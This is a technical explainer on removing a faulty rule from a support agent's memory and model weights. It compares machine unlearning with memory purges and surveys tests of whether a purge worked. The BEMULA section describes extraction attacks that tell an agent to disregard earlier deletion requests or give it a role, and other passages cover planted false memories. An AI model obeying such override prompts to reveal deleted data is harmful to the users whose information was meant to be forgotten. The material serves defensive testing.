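| Deletions | Shards to retrain | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

After 60 deletions, the shards save almost nothing. This fits the report by Bourtoule and colleagues that sharding helps only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards.

Dividing a shard into slices reduces the retraining needed to forget an item. The software trains on the first slice, saves the weights, adds the next slice and continues. To forget an item in the 30th slice, it resumes from the weights it saved after the 29th. Each step also goes over the earlier slices again, so later steps take longer, and a restart avoids only about a third of the shard's training on average.

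With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing eight items from the Purchase dataset was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. The formula gives a factor of about 3 for the shards alone, and the slices account for most of the rest. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, removing 39 items was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this loss to about 2 points by starting from a model already trained on other data.

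### Exact and approximate unlearning

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classifies SISA as an exact method. Bourtoule and colleagues consider unlearning successful if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained without the removed item. They compare distributions because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

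Retraining a large language model costs too much for most deletion requests, so developers usually adjust the finished model's weights instead. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses training on the unwanted items, which makes the model less likely to reproduce them. Such methods are approximate, and their results often don't last. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods that appear to work can fail recovery tests. Forgotten content has come back when researchers changed the prompt, sampled many answers or trained the model further. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), further training can bring it back even if the new data is harmless and doesn't contain the forgotten content.

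Forgotten content can also return when a company compresses a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) tested standard unlearning methods at 4 bits per weight and found that more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back.

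Newer unlearning methods are better at keeping forgotten content from returning after quantization. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model's score on questions about forgotten news articles rose by 9 points after 4-bit quantization, to 29 out of 100. On forgotten books, the score fell by 5 points to 25. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still describes many unlearning methods as vulnerable.

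Purging faulty content has a less strict aim than exact unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues exclude the repair of models that an attacker has poisoned, because such a model only has to regain its accuracy, which requires far less than exact forgetting. Likewise, an operator whose agent has stored a wrong refund rule needs the agent to make correct decisions, and can tolerate a trace that only a determined attacker could extract. A rule that returns through quantization is a more serious problem, because this happens during ordinary maintenance, without an attacker.

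Unlearning can also damage knowledge close to its target. Xu and colleagues find that broad tests of a model's remaining abilities can miss this damage. For example, suppressing a wrong refund rule might weaken what the model knows about refunds in general without lowering its overall scores.

### Which parts correspond

The parts of a training run match the parts of an agent's memory fairly closely.

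| Machine unlearning | Agent memory | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Training item to forget | Root | r4 |
| Trained model | Derived memories | s1, s2, f1 and n1 |
| Shard | The records a writer sees at once, or one time segment | r1 to r5 |
| Weights saved between slices | Checkpoint | A copy of the store from before r4 arrived |
| Retraining without the item | Replay | Writing the four texts again |
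| Model that never saw the item | Twin agent | An agent that never read r4 |

The comparison is closest where items have been blended together. Bourtoule and colleagues know of no efficient way to measure what one item contributed to a network's weights, so to remove its influence the developer has to return to a state saved before the item arrived or start again. An operator who wants to remove r4's influence from s1 faces the same choice.

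Small shards limit the damage in the same way small writer windows do. A shard must be retrained if any of its items must be deleted, just as a derived memory must be purged if any raw record behind it is faulty. The drawbacks are also similar, since a model trained on a small shard may not learn a hard task and a writer with a small window can't draw conclusions that span many sessions.

SISA also depends on isolation. If the voting step had learned anything from the training data, the developer might have to retrain that step too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered adding a controller, a model that learns which shard's model to trust, but decided that the small gain in accuracy wasn't worth the extra retraining. The reflection f1 in the support agent's memory is like this controller, because it stores a combination of s1 and s2. The pipeline had already broken the isolation between the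 two windows by showing s1 to the writer of s2. A developer could instead have the agent read separate summaries when it answers a question, without storing a combined conclusion. Each window would then stay isolated, as long as the pipeline didn't extract new memories from the answers.

Another idea from SISA is to group the data most likely to need deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues show that this can reduce retraining when a company knows which users tend to ask for erasure. Similarly, the operator of a support agent could summarise customers' messages separately from help pages, so that a wrong help page would affect only the summaries of help pages.

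### Where the comparison fails

A trained model resembles a single rolling summary of its entire training set. Each training item affects every later update, so a developer can't show that any part of the weights is clean. A memory store consists of separate texts. If the lineage is complete, the operator can list every text that r4 could have influenced and keep the others without reading them. The operator can also block the listed texts within seconds, whereas a developer can't switch off the part of a network that learned the wrong rule.

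Exactness is also much easier to achieve for stored text. Replay experiments by Yao and colleagues showed that an agent can match its twin without any change to the model's weights. Quantizing the model can't bring back a deleted summary, although re-indexing or restoring a backup can.

The comparison is harder to make because many of an agent's later records, such as customers' replies, are responses to what the agent did, whereas the remaining training items in SISA are the same whatever the model learned from the deleted one. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a replay can't simply assume that every other action stays the same. A retrained model is a clear standard because developers know exactly which data to leave out, but for an agent, someone has to decide which later events to keep, and different choices lead to different twins.

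A fixed order of records lets a replay start at the fault. SISA has to create such an order with its slices, so a developer can put data it may have to delete into the last slice, whereas an agent's operator can't choose when a bad record arrives.

Unlearning also aims to remove information without replacing it, whereas a wrong refund rule needs a replacement. In memory, the operator can write the corrected rule into r4. In model weights, knowledge editing similarly replaces one fact with another. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only if someone has tested whether the old fact still has influence.

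### When the fault is in the weights

For some agents, machine unlearning is part of the repair. A company may have fine-tuned its model on past sessions, some of which contain the false rule. Or the model may have learned a false claim from its original training data, as could easily happen with a popular medical myth. In either case, the agent may still state the claim even after the operator cleans the whole store.

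Most operators can first try the simpler remedy of putting the correct rule in the agent's context. This usually overrides what the model learned in training, although models sometimes still used the trained value in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues. If a model has learned a company's private refund rule wrongly, the error is more likely to come from fine-tuning on old sessions than from the original training data.

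*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term backflow for content that moves between weights and memory after a deletion. The model regenerates a forgotten fact, the pipeline saves it as a new memory, and later sessions retrieve it. Content can also flow the other way if the operator trains the model on unpurged memories. The paper's method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, cleans the memory first so that the change to the weights doesn't start from contaminated text. An operator who regularly trains on agent memories should follow the same order and also remove purged texts from any data waiting for the next training run.

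In the memory step, the software adds the unwanted records to a blocklist, follows the dependency graph to their descendants, and deletes the records and their embeddings. It rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist holds more than 100 entries. The paper is inconsistent about derived memories. Its formula removes every descendant, but its description keeps descendants that also have sound sources and marks reflections as outdated. Under the description, s1 could stay because four of its five records are sound, so the formula is safer for a wrong rule.

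The second step retrains the model to minimise

L = L_keep + λ*T*² L_forget.

L_keep is the model's ordinary training error on questions it should still answer. L_forget measures how far its predictions on the unwanted questions are from those of a model with random weights. λ sets the weight of L_forget, and *T* smooths the predictions before the comparison. The aim is to make the model uncertain, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong. In one series of tests, a λ below 0.5 hardly reduced accuracy on the unwanted questions, and a λ of 3 or more lowered accuracy on other questions to 66%.

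Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 stored memories. The next table shows the results after the agent had to forget 100 questions from MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The last column shows the success of an attack that guesses whether the model trained on a given item, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on other questions | Attack |
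|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning the memory barely changed the agent's answers, because the model could answer most of the exam questions without it. After both steps, searches no longer found any of the items the agent was meant to forget, but it still answered 73% of the questions correctly. The agent was far from forgetting the material, though medical knowledge comes from so many sources that deleting 100 questions could hardly remove it.

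The only direct demonstration of backflow is a case study in the paper's supplement. None of these measurements records whether the agent wrote forgotten content back into its memory. In another comparison, rebuilding the memory from the retained records without changing the weights reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions to 72.0%, close to the full method's 71.3%. This would suggest that recomputation alone was enough, but the full method's figures in this test of 100 forgotten items are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for 1,000 items, so one of the two sets may be a mistake.

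### When memory seems to undo unlearning

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has unlearned something still forgets it when it works as an agent. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They trained the models on all the authors, then made them forget ten using one of three approximate methods: gradient difference (GD), KL minimisation (KL) or negative preference optimisation (NPO). Finally, they connected each model to a Mem0 memory, a search tool over stored author profiles, or both.

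The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Each cell gives the word overlap with the reference answers, from 0 to 100, first for the forgotten authors and then for the others.

| Method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
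| KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL looked the most thorough when Lin and colleagues tested the model alone. Its score on the forgotten authors rose from 16.8 to 30.1 with memory, and to 36.9 with memory and search, the highest of the three. They conclude that memory can restore access to content that unlearning has removed from the weights, and that testing the model alone doesn't predict how the complete agent behaves.

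The numbers support the second conclusion better than the first. According to a note on the paper's setup diagram, the memory and the search profiles held no record of the forgotten authors, although the description of the data mentions profiles for all 200. If the note is right, the agent can't have read the missing facts from its memory. Retrieved texts about other authors may have prompted the model to recall what was left in its weights, or may have shown it what a good answer looks like, which also raises word overlap. Scores for the other authors rose much more, which suggests that memory repaired general damage from the unlearning.

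Search didn't restore the content either. Search alone lowered the scores on both groups of authors in every case, and in the GD test the model gave an empty answer to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors. In the KL test with memory and search, the agent used the search tool for only 0.5% of those questions, so search results can't explain the score of 36.9. Memory had little effect on the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score on forgotten authors rose from 39.5 to 40.9.

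### Repairing skills stored as weights

Some agents deliberately store part of their memory as weights. For example, a developer may teach an agent to use certain tools by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. If one of those tools changes its interface, the adapter still makes the agent produce calls in the old format.

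Zhao and colleagues tested this case with MemoRepair on an adapter that had learned tool use from ToolBench. They compared repairing only the stored texts, only the weights, and both. The forgetting score measures how well the repair suppressed behaviour that the skill had learned from invalid material. The task score is the same formula-based score they used in their main tests, where 0 means no loss.

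| Repair | Actions using invalid information | Forgetting score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7 | −7.42 |
| Stored texts only | 0% | 12.5 | −5.22 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7 | −3.00 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4 | −1.86 |

Repairing the texts alone left the skill almost unchanged. When only the weights were repaired, outdated procedures stayed in the store and the agent kept using them. An operator who has trained a skill on faulty memories therefore has to repair both the texts and the weights.

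For the weights, Zhao and colleagues compared seven approximate methods with full retraining on the material that was still valid.

| Method | Forgetting score | Repairs that passed validation | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8 | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2 | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| Synchronized Backflow Unlearning | 86.9 | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| LUNE, MemoRepair's default | 86.4 | 84.9% | 1.0 |
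| NPO | 81.7 | 72.4% | 1.3 |

A retrained adapter is never trained on the invalid material, so its score of 91.8 is probably close to the best possible on this test. LUNE scored within 6 points of that in about an eighth of the time, but 15% of its repairs failed validation, so the agent would lose those skills until someone retrained them. Zhao and colleagues don't claim exact erasure for any of the approximate methods.

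Full retraining is often worthwhile for a faulty skill. An adapter is small, and the base model was never trained on the company's memories, so the developer can discard the adapter and train a new one on clean records. A company that retrains often could borrow from SISA and train a separate adapter on each quarter's records, though each might then have too little training data.

In all these cases, the developer has to know which memories went into the adapter. MemoRepair uses the lineage graph to split a skill's training material into a part to forget and a part to keep. If the graph doesn't allow this split, MemoRepair removes the skill.

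## Testing whether a purge worked

Once the operator has withdrawn r4 and its descendants and rebuilt the summaries, the agent should handle refunds as if the false rule had never been in its memory. The operator can check this by inspecting the store, questioning the agent and observing its decisions. A purge can pass any one of these tests while the fault survives in a form that the test doesn't detect.

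### Searching for the faulty text

A text search is the easiest test. A match usually means the purge missed something, but no match is weak evidence that it worked. In the refund example, a search for "no approval" would miss every faulty text except s1, and it would also return correct records about small refunds.

Content can survive a purge even when no single entry contains it. For *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) made up codes consisting of a region, a word and a number, and stored the three parts in separate records along with the rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memory states contained the complete code, yet three open models reconstructed it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. A wrong rule can survive in the same way. For example, one note might say that managers handle only complaints and another that the agent issues all refunds, which together imply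 that large refunds need no approval.

### Listing the surviving descendants

The operator can also recompute the closure of r4 and check that every text in it is out of use or replaced by a version with clean parents. This check should include embeddings, caches and history tables. It catches a repair job that stopped halfway or a memory the pipeline saved during the purge. It can't detect entries with missing lineage or independent copies of the rule. OpenClaw's documentation likewise warns that an empty preview doesn't certify a complete purge.

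Purged content can also return after a test has confirmed its removal. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report on a health assistant called Kicker, researchers deleted an itinerary entry and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the system had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry with the itinerary reappeared. The original messages were still available, so the software could extract the fact again. The operator should repeat the check after the next background job that writes memories.

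### Asking the agent

Asking the agent questions can reveal a fault that remains in different words. For example, asking "Does a 900-dollar refund need a manager's approval?" tests both what the agent's search finds and what the model concludes from it. But a correct answer may only mean that the search missed the faulty entry this time.

*MemCut* measures how much this matters using 456 secrets hidden in long conversations, each stated in some messages and implied by others. After deleting messages, it tested the same model on each secret in two ways. For native recovery, the model received only what the agent's own search found. For residual recovery, it received every surviving entry that came from the annotated evidence. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly when the store held the original messages.

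| State of the store | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 91–95% | 94–100% |
| Without the messages that state the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Without ten more messages, chosen by a model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

In the last row, questions through the agent's own search missed at least three quarters of the secrets that the model could still work out. An operator can bypass the search, as the researchers did, by giving a model every remaining entry about refunds and asking it what the policy is. The researchers knew which entries to include because they had designed the evidence, but an operator doesn't know and so has to select broadly.

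The questions should also vary, since one kind may recover content that another doesn't. Yao and colleagues used six kinds, including an ordinary task, a direct question, a request to list everything the agent knows and a sentence to complete. The operator should put the questions to the complete agent as well as to its memory, because content can also return through the model's weights or its tools, as Lin and colleagues point out.

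A test can also pass because of a mistake in its design. Saleh and colleagues first asked models for an answer in one format and scored it with a program that expected another. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. A refusal can also look like forgetting. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini never revealed a token when the researchers posed as developers, but it revealed the same tokens in 66% of conversations when they asked directly. The operator can catch both problems by running every question on a copy of the store from before the purge, because a question that doesn't expose the fault there can't show that the fault is gone.

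### Comparing decisions with a clean agent

An agent can act on a rule without stating it, as the agents in the revoked-preference test did. The operator therefore has to give the agent cases to decide, using simulated payments, and record what it does. The operator also has to compare the results with those of an otherwise identical agent that never held the fault.

Saleh and colleagues compared pairs of agents using secret codes. One agent received a message containing the code, summarised it and then lost the original message. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message. When asked directly, the first agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, gave the code in 68% of 200 cases and the second in none, so the difference can be attributed to the original message. This comparison matters more for a refund rule, because a clean agent won't guess a random code but may well approve a refund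 it shouldn't.

A simpler comparison is to ask the same question again after removing the known faulty entry. In *MemPoison* (2026), a study of planted false memories, more than 90% of the corrupted answers returned to the clean answer after the researchers deleted the planted entry and reran the search. This shows that the entry caused those errors, but not that the rest of the store is clean. *MemAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to find planted memories, reports that removing one has little effect when others support the same behaviour, as s1, s2, f1 and n1 do.

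Checking only an agent's decisions can also miss a fault that questions would reveal. In *MemSecBench*, agents recalled planted content in 76.1% of cases but let it shape their decisions in only 53.7%. Comparing the agent with a clean reference agent won't reveal a fault they share. If r7 quotes the old help page and the operator doesn't know this, the reference agent will read r7 too. Both agents may then pay large refunds without approval, and the comparison will show no difference, so the operator also has to check the decisions against the actual refund policy.

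### Checking sound memories and relearning

An agent with an empty memory would pass most of these tests, so the operator also has to check what the purge should have kept. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a test of recovery from 30 planted harmful entries. Its score is

2*EU*/(*E* + *U*) × *R*,

where *E* is the share of harmful content removed, *U* the share of usefulness kept and *R* the resistance to the content coming back. Doing nothing gives *E* = 0 and wiping the store gives *U* = 0, so both score zero. A purge with *E* = 0.9, *U* = 0.6 and *R* = 1 would score 0.72. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, because they search for injected instructions and leaked secrets rather than plausible false statements. When a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise legitimate memory, no automatic method removed it without also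 destroying the useful part.

*MemSecBench* also identifies keeping sound memories as the main obstacle to selective repair. The questions should ask for individual facts, since a general impression can hide losses. In one of Chen and colleagues' settings, 19% of answers passed a model's overall check but failed when the model checked two or three facts separately. The questions can detect damage only to the facts they cover, so some should concern the subject of the fault and others unrelated records.

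A purge can also prevent an agent from learning. If the operator blocks any new memory that resembles the old refund rule, the software might also reject the corrected help page, which shares most of its words with the false one. To test for this, the operator can give the agent a new rule on the same subject and ask about it in a new session.

### BEMULA

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tests in a benchmark called BEMULA. Its 50 synthetic users make 135 requests to forget something over a total of 746 sessions and 36,900 turns of conversation.

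| Type of request | Number | What the agent should forget |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 32 | One fact, such as a medical examination |
| Compositional | 23 | Several named facts |
| Semantic | 26 | A whole category, such as all financial information |
| Inferential | 13 | A conclusion the user never stated, such as how long they have lived at their address |
| Temporal | 20 | Everything from a certain period |
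| Replacement | 21 | An old value, which the user replaces with a new one |

Every dialogue has a control version that is identical except that small talk of similar length replaces each request to forget and the assistant's confirmation. If a system can't state a fact after the control dialogue, it probably never stored that fact, so it gets no credit for failing to state it after the original dialogue. Without this rule, a system with no memory would seem to forget perfectly.

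The 1,742 questions belong to five groups, each with its own measure.

| Measure | Questions | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retention accuracy | 224 | The system states the fact after the control dialogue |
| Forgetting efficacy | 224 | After the request, it reports that the fact is unavailable without revealing it, or gives the new value if the user replaced the old one |
| Preservation | 150 | It answers questions about unrelated facts correctly in both versions |
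| Relearning accuracy | 114 | It learns a new, similar fact after the request |
| Attack robustness | 1,030 | A trick question that worked after the control dialogue fails after the request |

The trick questions ask indirectly, assign the agent a role, tell it to disregard earlier deletion requests, ask it to confirm a guess, or lead it to the fact in several steps. The overall score is

√(efficacy × robustness) × √(preservation × relearning),

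so a system that scores zero on any of the four gets zero overall. The strictest measure, the request pass rate, counts a request only if the system gets all of its questions right, together with the three questions about unrelated facts in the same dialogue.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a model given the whole conversation in its context, using up to three language models. No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The next table shows some of the results, in percent.

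| System and model | Retention | Efficacy | Preservation | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 78.9 | 25.6 | 12.4 |
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 27.6 | 23.1 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 89.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |

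The pass rate is low partly because a request passes only if every answer is correct. An average request requires about 15 answers, so a system that got each one right 80% of the time, independently, would pass only about 4% of requests. The other measures show more clearly what went wrong.

Often, the request never changed the store. A simple system that saves every message just saved the request too. SimpleMem condenses each group of messages once and never edits the result, and LightMem updates its store offline, too late for the test. In the version that Xie and colleagues describe, Mem0 could delete facts automatically, but its wrong answers usually stated the value covered by the request word for word. LangMem was the only system that could remove memories on request during the dialogue, and the researchers had to switch this function on. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem's efficacy fell from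 66.7% in the shortest fifth of the dialogues to 21.9% in the longest fifth.

Old values also remained after they were replaced. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none resisted more than 30.5% of the attacks that tried to recover the old one. An operator who adds the right refund rule and asks one direct question could easily get the right answer while the wrong rule is still stored.

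Other systems removed or withheld too much. LangMem with GPT-5.6 Luna deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including a street address. The setup that gave the model the whole conversation had no store to delete from, but with DeepSeek, 66 of its 81 failures on preservation questions were blanket statements that it didn't have the information.

These results apply only partly to faulty content. The chats are synthetic and come from a single generation process, and a language model graded the answers, although it agreed with a human on 98 of 100 sampled items. More importantly, the users make their requests in ordinary language, and the researchers never called a delete function. An operator running a purge names the entries to remove, which avoids the most common failure, so the 1.5% doesn't predict how often such a purge would work. In BEMULA, an agent also scores mostly by reporting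 that information is unavailable, whereas the support agent has to give the correct refund rule, so the 21 replacement requests are the closest parallel.

### Planted markers

A planted marker is a unique string that a tester adds to a source before the pipeline processes it. Chen and colleagues used random session tokens as markers. Nobody could guess a token, so finding one in a summary or an answer proves that content passed there from the source. The tester can find it with an ordinary text search and doesn't need a model to judge the answers.

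Markers can also test the purge software itself. An operator can add a test document containing a marker to a copy of the system, let the pipeline summarise it, purge the document, and then search every database, cache and index for the marker. The purge missed any store where the marker still appears.

Not finding the string is much weaker evidence than finding it. A summary may drop the string but keep the document's meaning, as Chen and colleagues' summaries often did. An exact search also misses fragments. When Saleh and colleagues left the number out of their three-part codes, no model reconstructed a full code, but the region and the word still appeared in most answers.

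An invented rule, such as "refunds for orders in teal boxes need two signatures", would be a better marker for faulty content. A clean agent would hardly ever produce it, and a reader could recognise it in any wording, although this brings back the need for a judge. The operator should plant several markers in different places. In tests of what models memorise during training, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that the results changed with the placement and spacing of marker strings and with the information supplied with the question.

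### Measuring false positives

A test's false-positive floor is the rate at which it reports a fault in an agent that never held one. Yao and colleagues measured this by running every question on the clean agent, and discarded any question with a floor above zero. They also discarded a model acting as judge because it reported leaks in 34% of clean cases, which would have made a perfect purge appear to fail about a third of the time.

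Even after a successful purge, a model may approve a large refund because it tends to please customers or because many companies approve such refunds. An operator can't discard every refund question that might produce this error, so the useful measure is the repaired agent's error rate minus the clean agent's.

Small tests can't precisely measure a small excess of errors in the repaired agent. Suppose the clean agent wrongly pays 4 of 200 large refunds and the repaired agent wrongly pays 5. The excess is 0.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval is about −2.4 to +3.4 points. If the agents wrongly pay 20 and 25 of 1,000 refunds instead, the interval narrows to about −0.8 to +1.8 points. The operator should decide in advance how large an excess would be acceptable, then test enough cases to rule out a larger one.

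### A test plan for the refund agent

The operator needs three copies of the support agent, all with the same model, prompt and tools, and with simulated payments.

- **The faulty copy** uses the store from before the purge. It shows whether each question can expose the fault.
- **The repaired copy** uses the store that the operator wants to return to service.
- **The clean reference** starts from a checkpoint made before r4 arrived. The operator adds the corrected help page in place of r4 and runs the same sound release of the memory writer on all the other records.

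The copies shouldn't save new memories during the tests, except to test relearning. Otherwise, a question that mentions the false rule could put it back into the store. When Saleh and colleagues let Qwen save a code it had recovered, Qwen repeated the code in all 76 later sessions, compared with 64 without the save.

| What to test | Example | What the repaired copy should do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | "Does a 900-dollar refund need a manager's approval?" | Answer that it does |
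| The rule inside a task | "A customer wants 800 dollars back today. Write the reply." | Promise no payment before approval |
| The conclusion in s1 | "Was the nine-day wait for the 900-dollar refund avoidable?" | Not blame an unnecessary approval |
| The advice in f1 and n1 | "What is the best way to settle a large claim?" | Not recommend immediate payment |
| A user's wrong guess | "You can pay 900 dollars straight away, right?" | Correct the user |
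| Decisions | Simulated requests for small and large refunds | Send only the large ones to a manager |
| Sound memories | "What happened with the 900-dollar refund?" | Mention the nine-day wait and the complaint |
| Relearning | A test message that changes the approval limit, then a question in a new session | Apply the new limit |

The small refunds show whether the agent has overcorrected and now sends every request to a manager. The operator should also give a model all the remaining entries about refunds and ask it the first five questions again, in case the agent's own search missed a faulty entry.

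The operator can return the memory to use if the results meet all of these conditions.

1. No faulty text in r4's closure is available to search, including after the next background job and re-indexing.
2. The repaired copy never states the false rule in answer to questions that exposed it in the faulty copy. If it does, the operator traces the entries it retrieved, treats the faulty one as a new root and repeats the purge.
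3. The repaired copy's excess of wrong payments is below the limit set in advance, for example with the whole confidence interval under 2 percentage points in 1,000 varied cases.
4. It answers questions about sound records about as well as the clean reference, and it learns the new limit.
5. The clean reference itself follows the refund policy well enough for the company to accept.

If only the last condition fails, another purge will help only if the reference read an undiscovered copy of the rule. The operator should search the raw records for a copy and, if there is none, have the payment software block large refunds that a manager hasn't approved.
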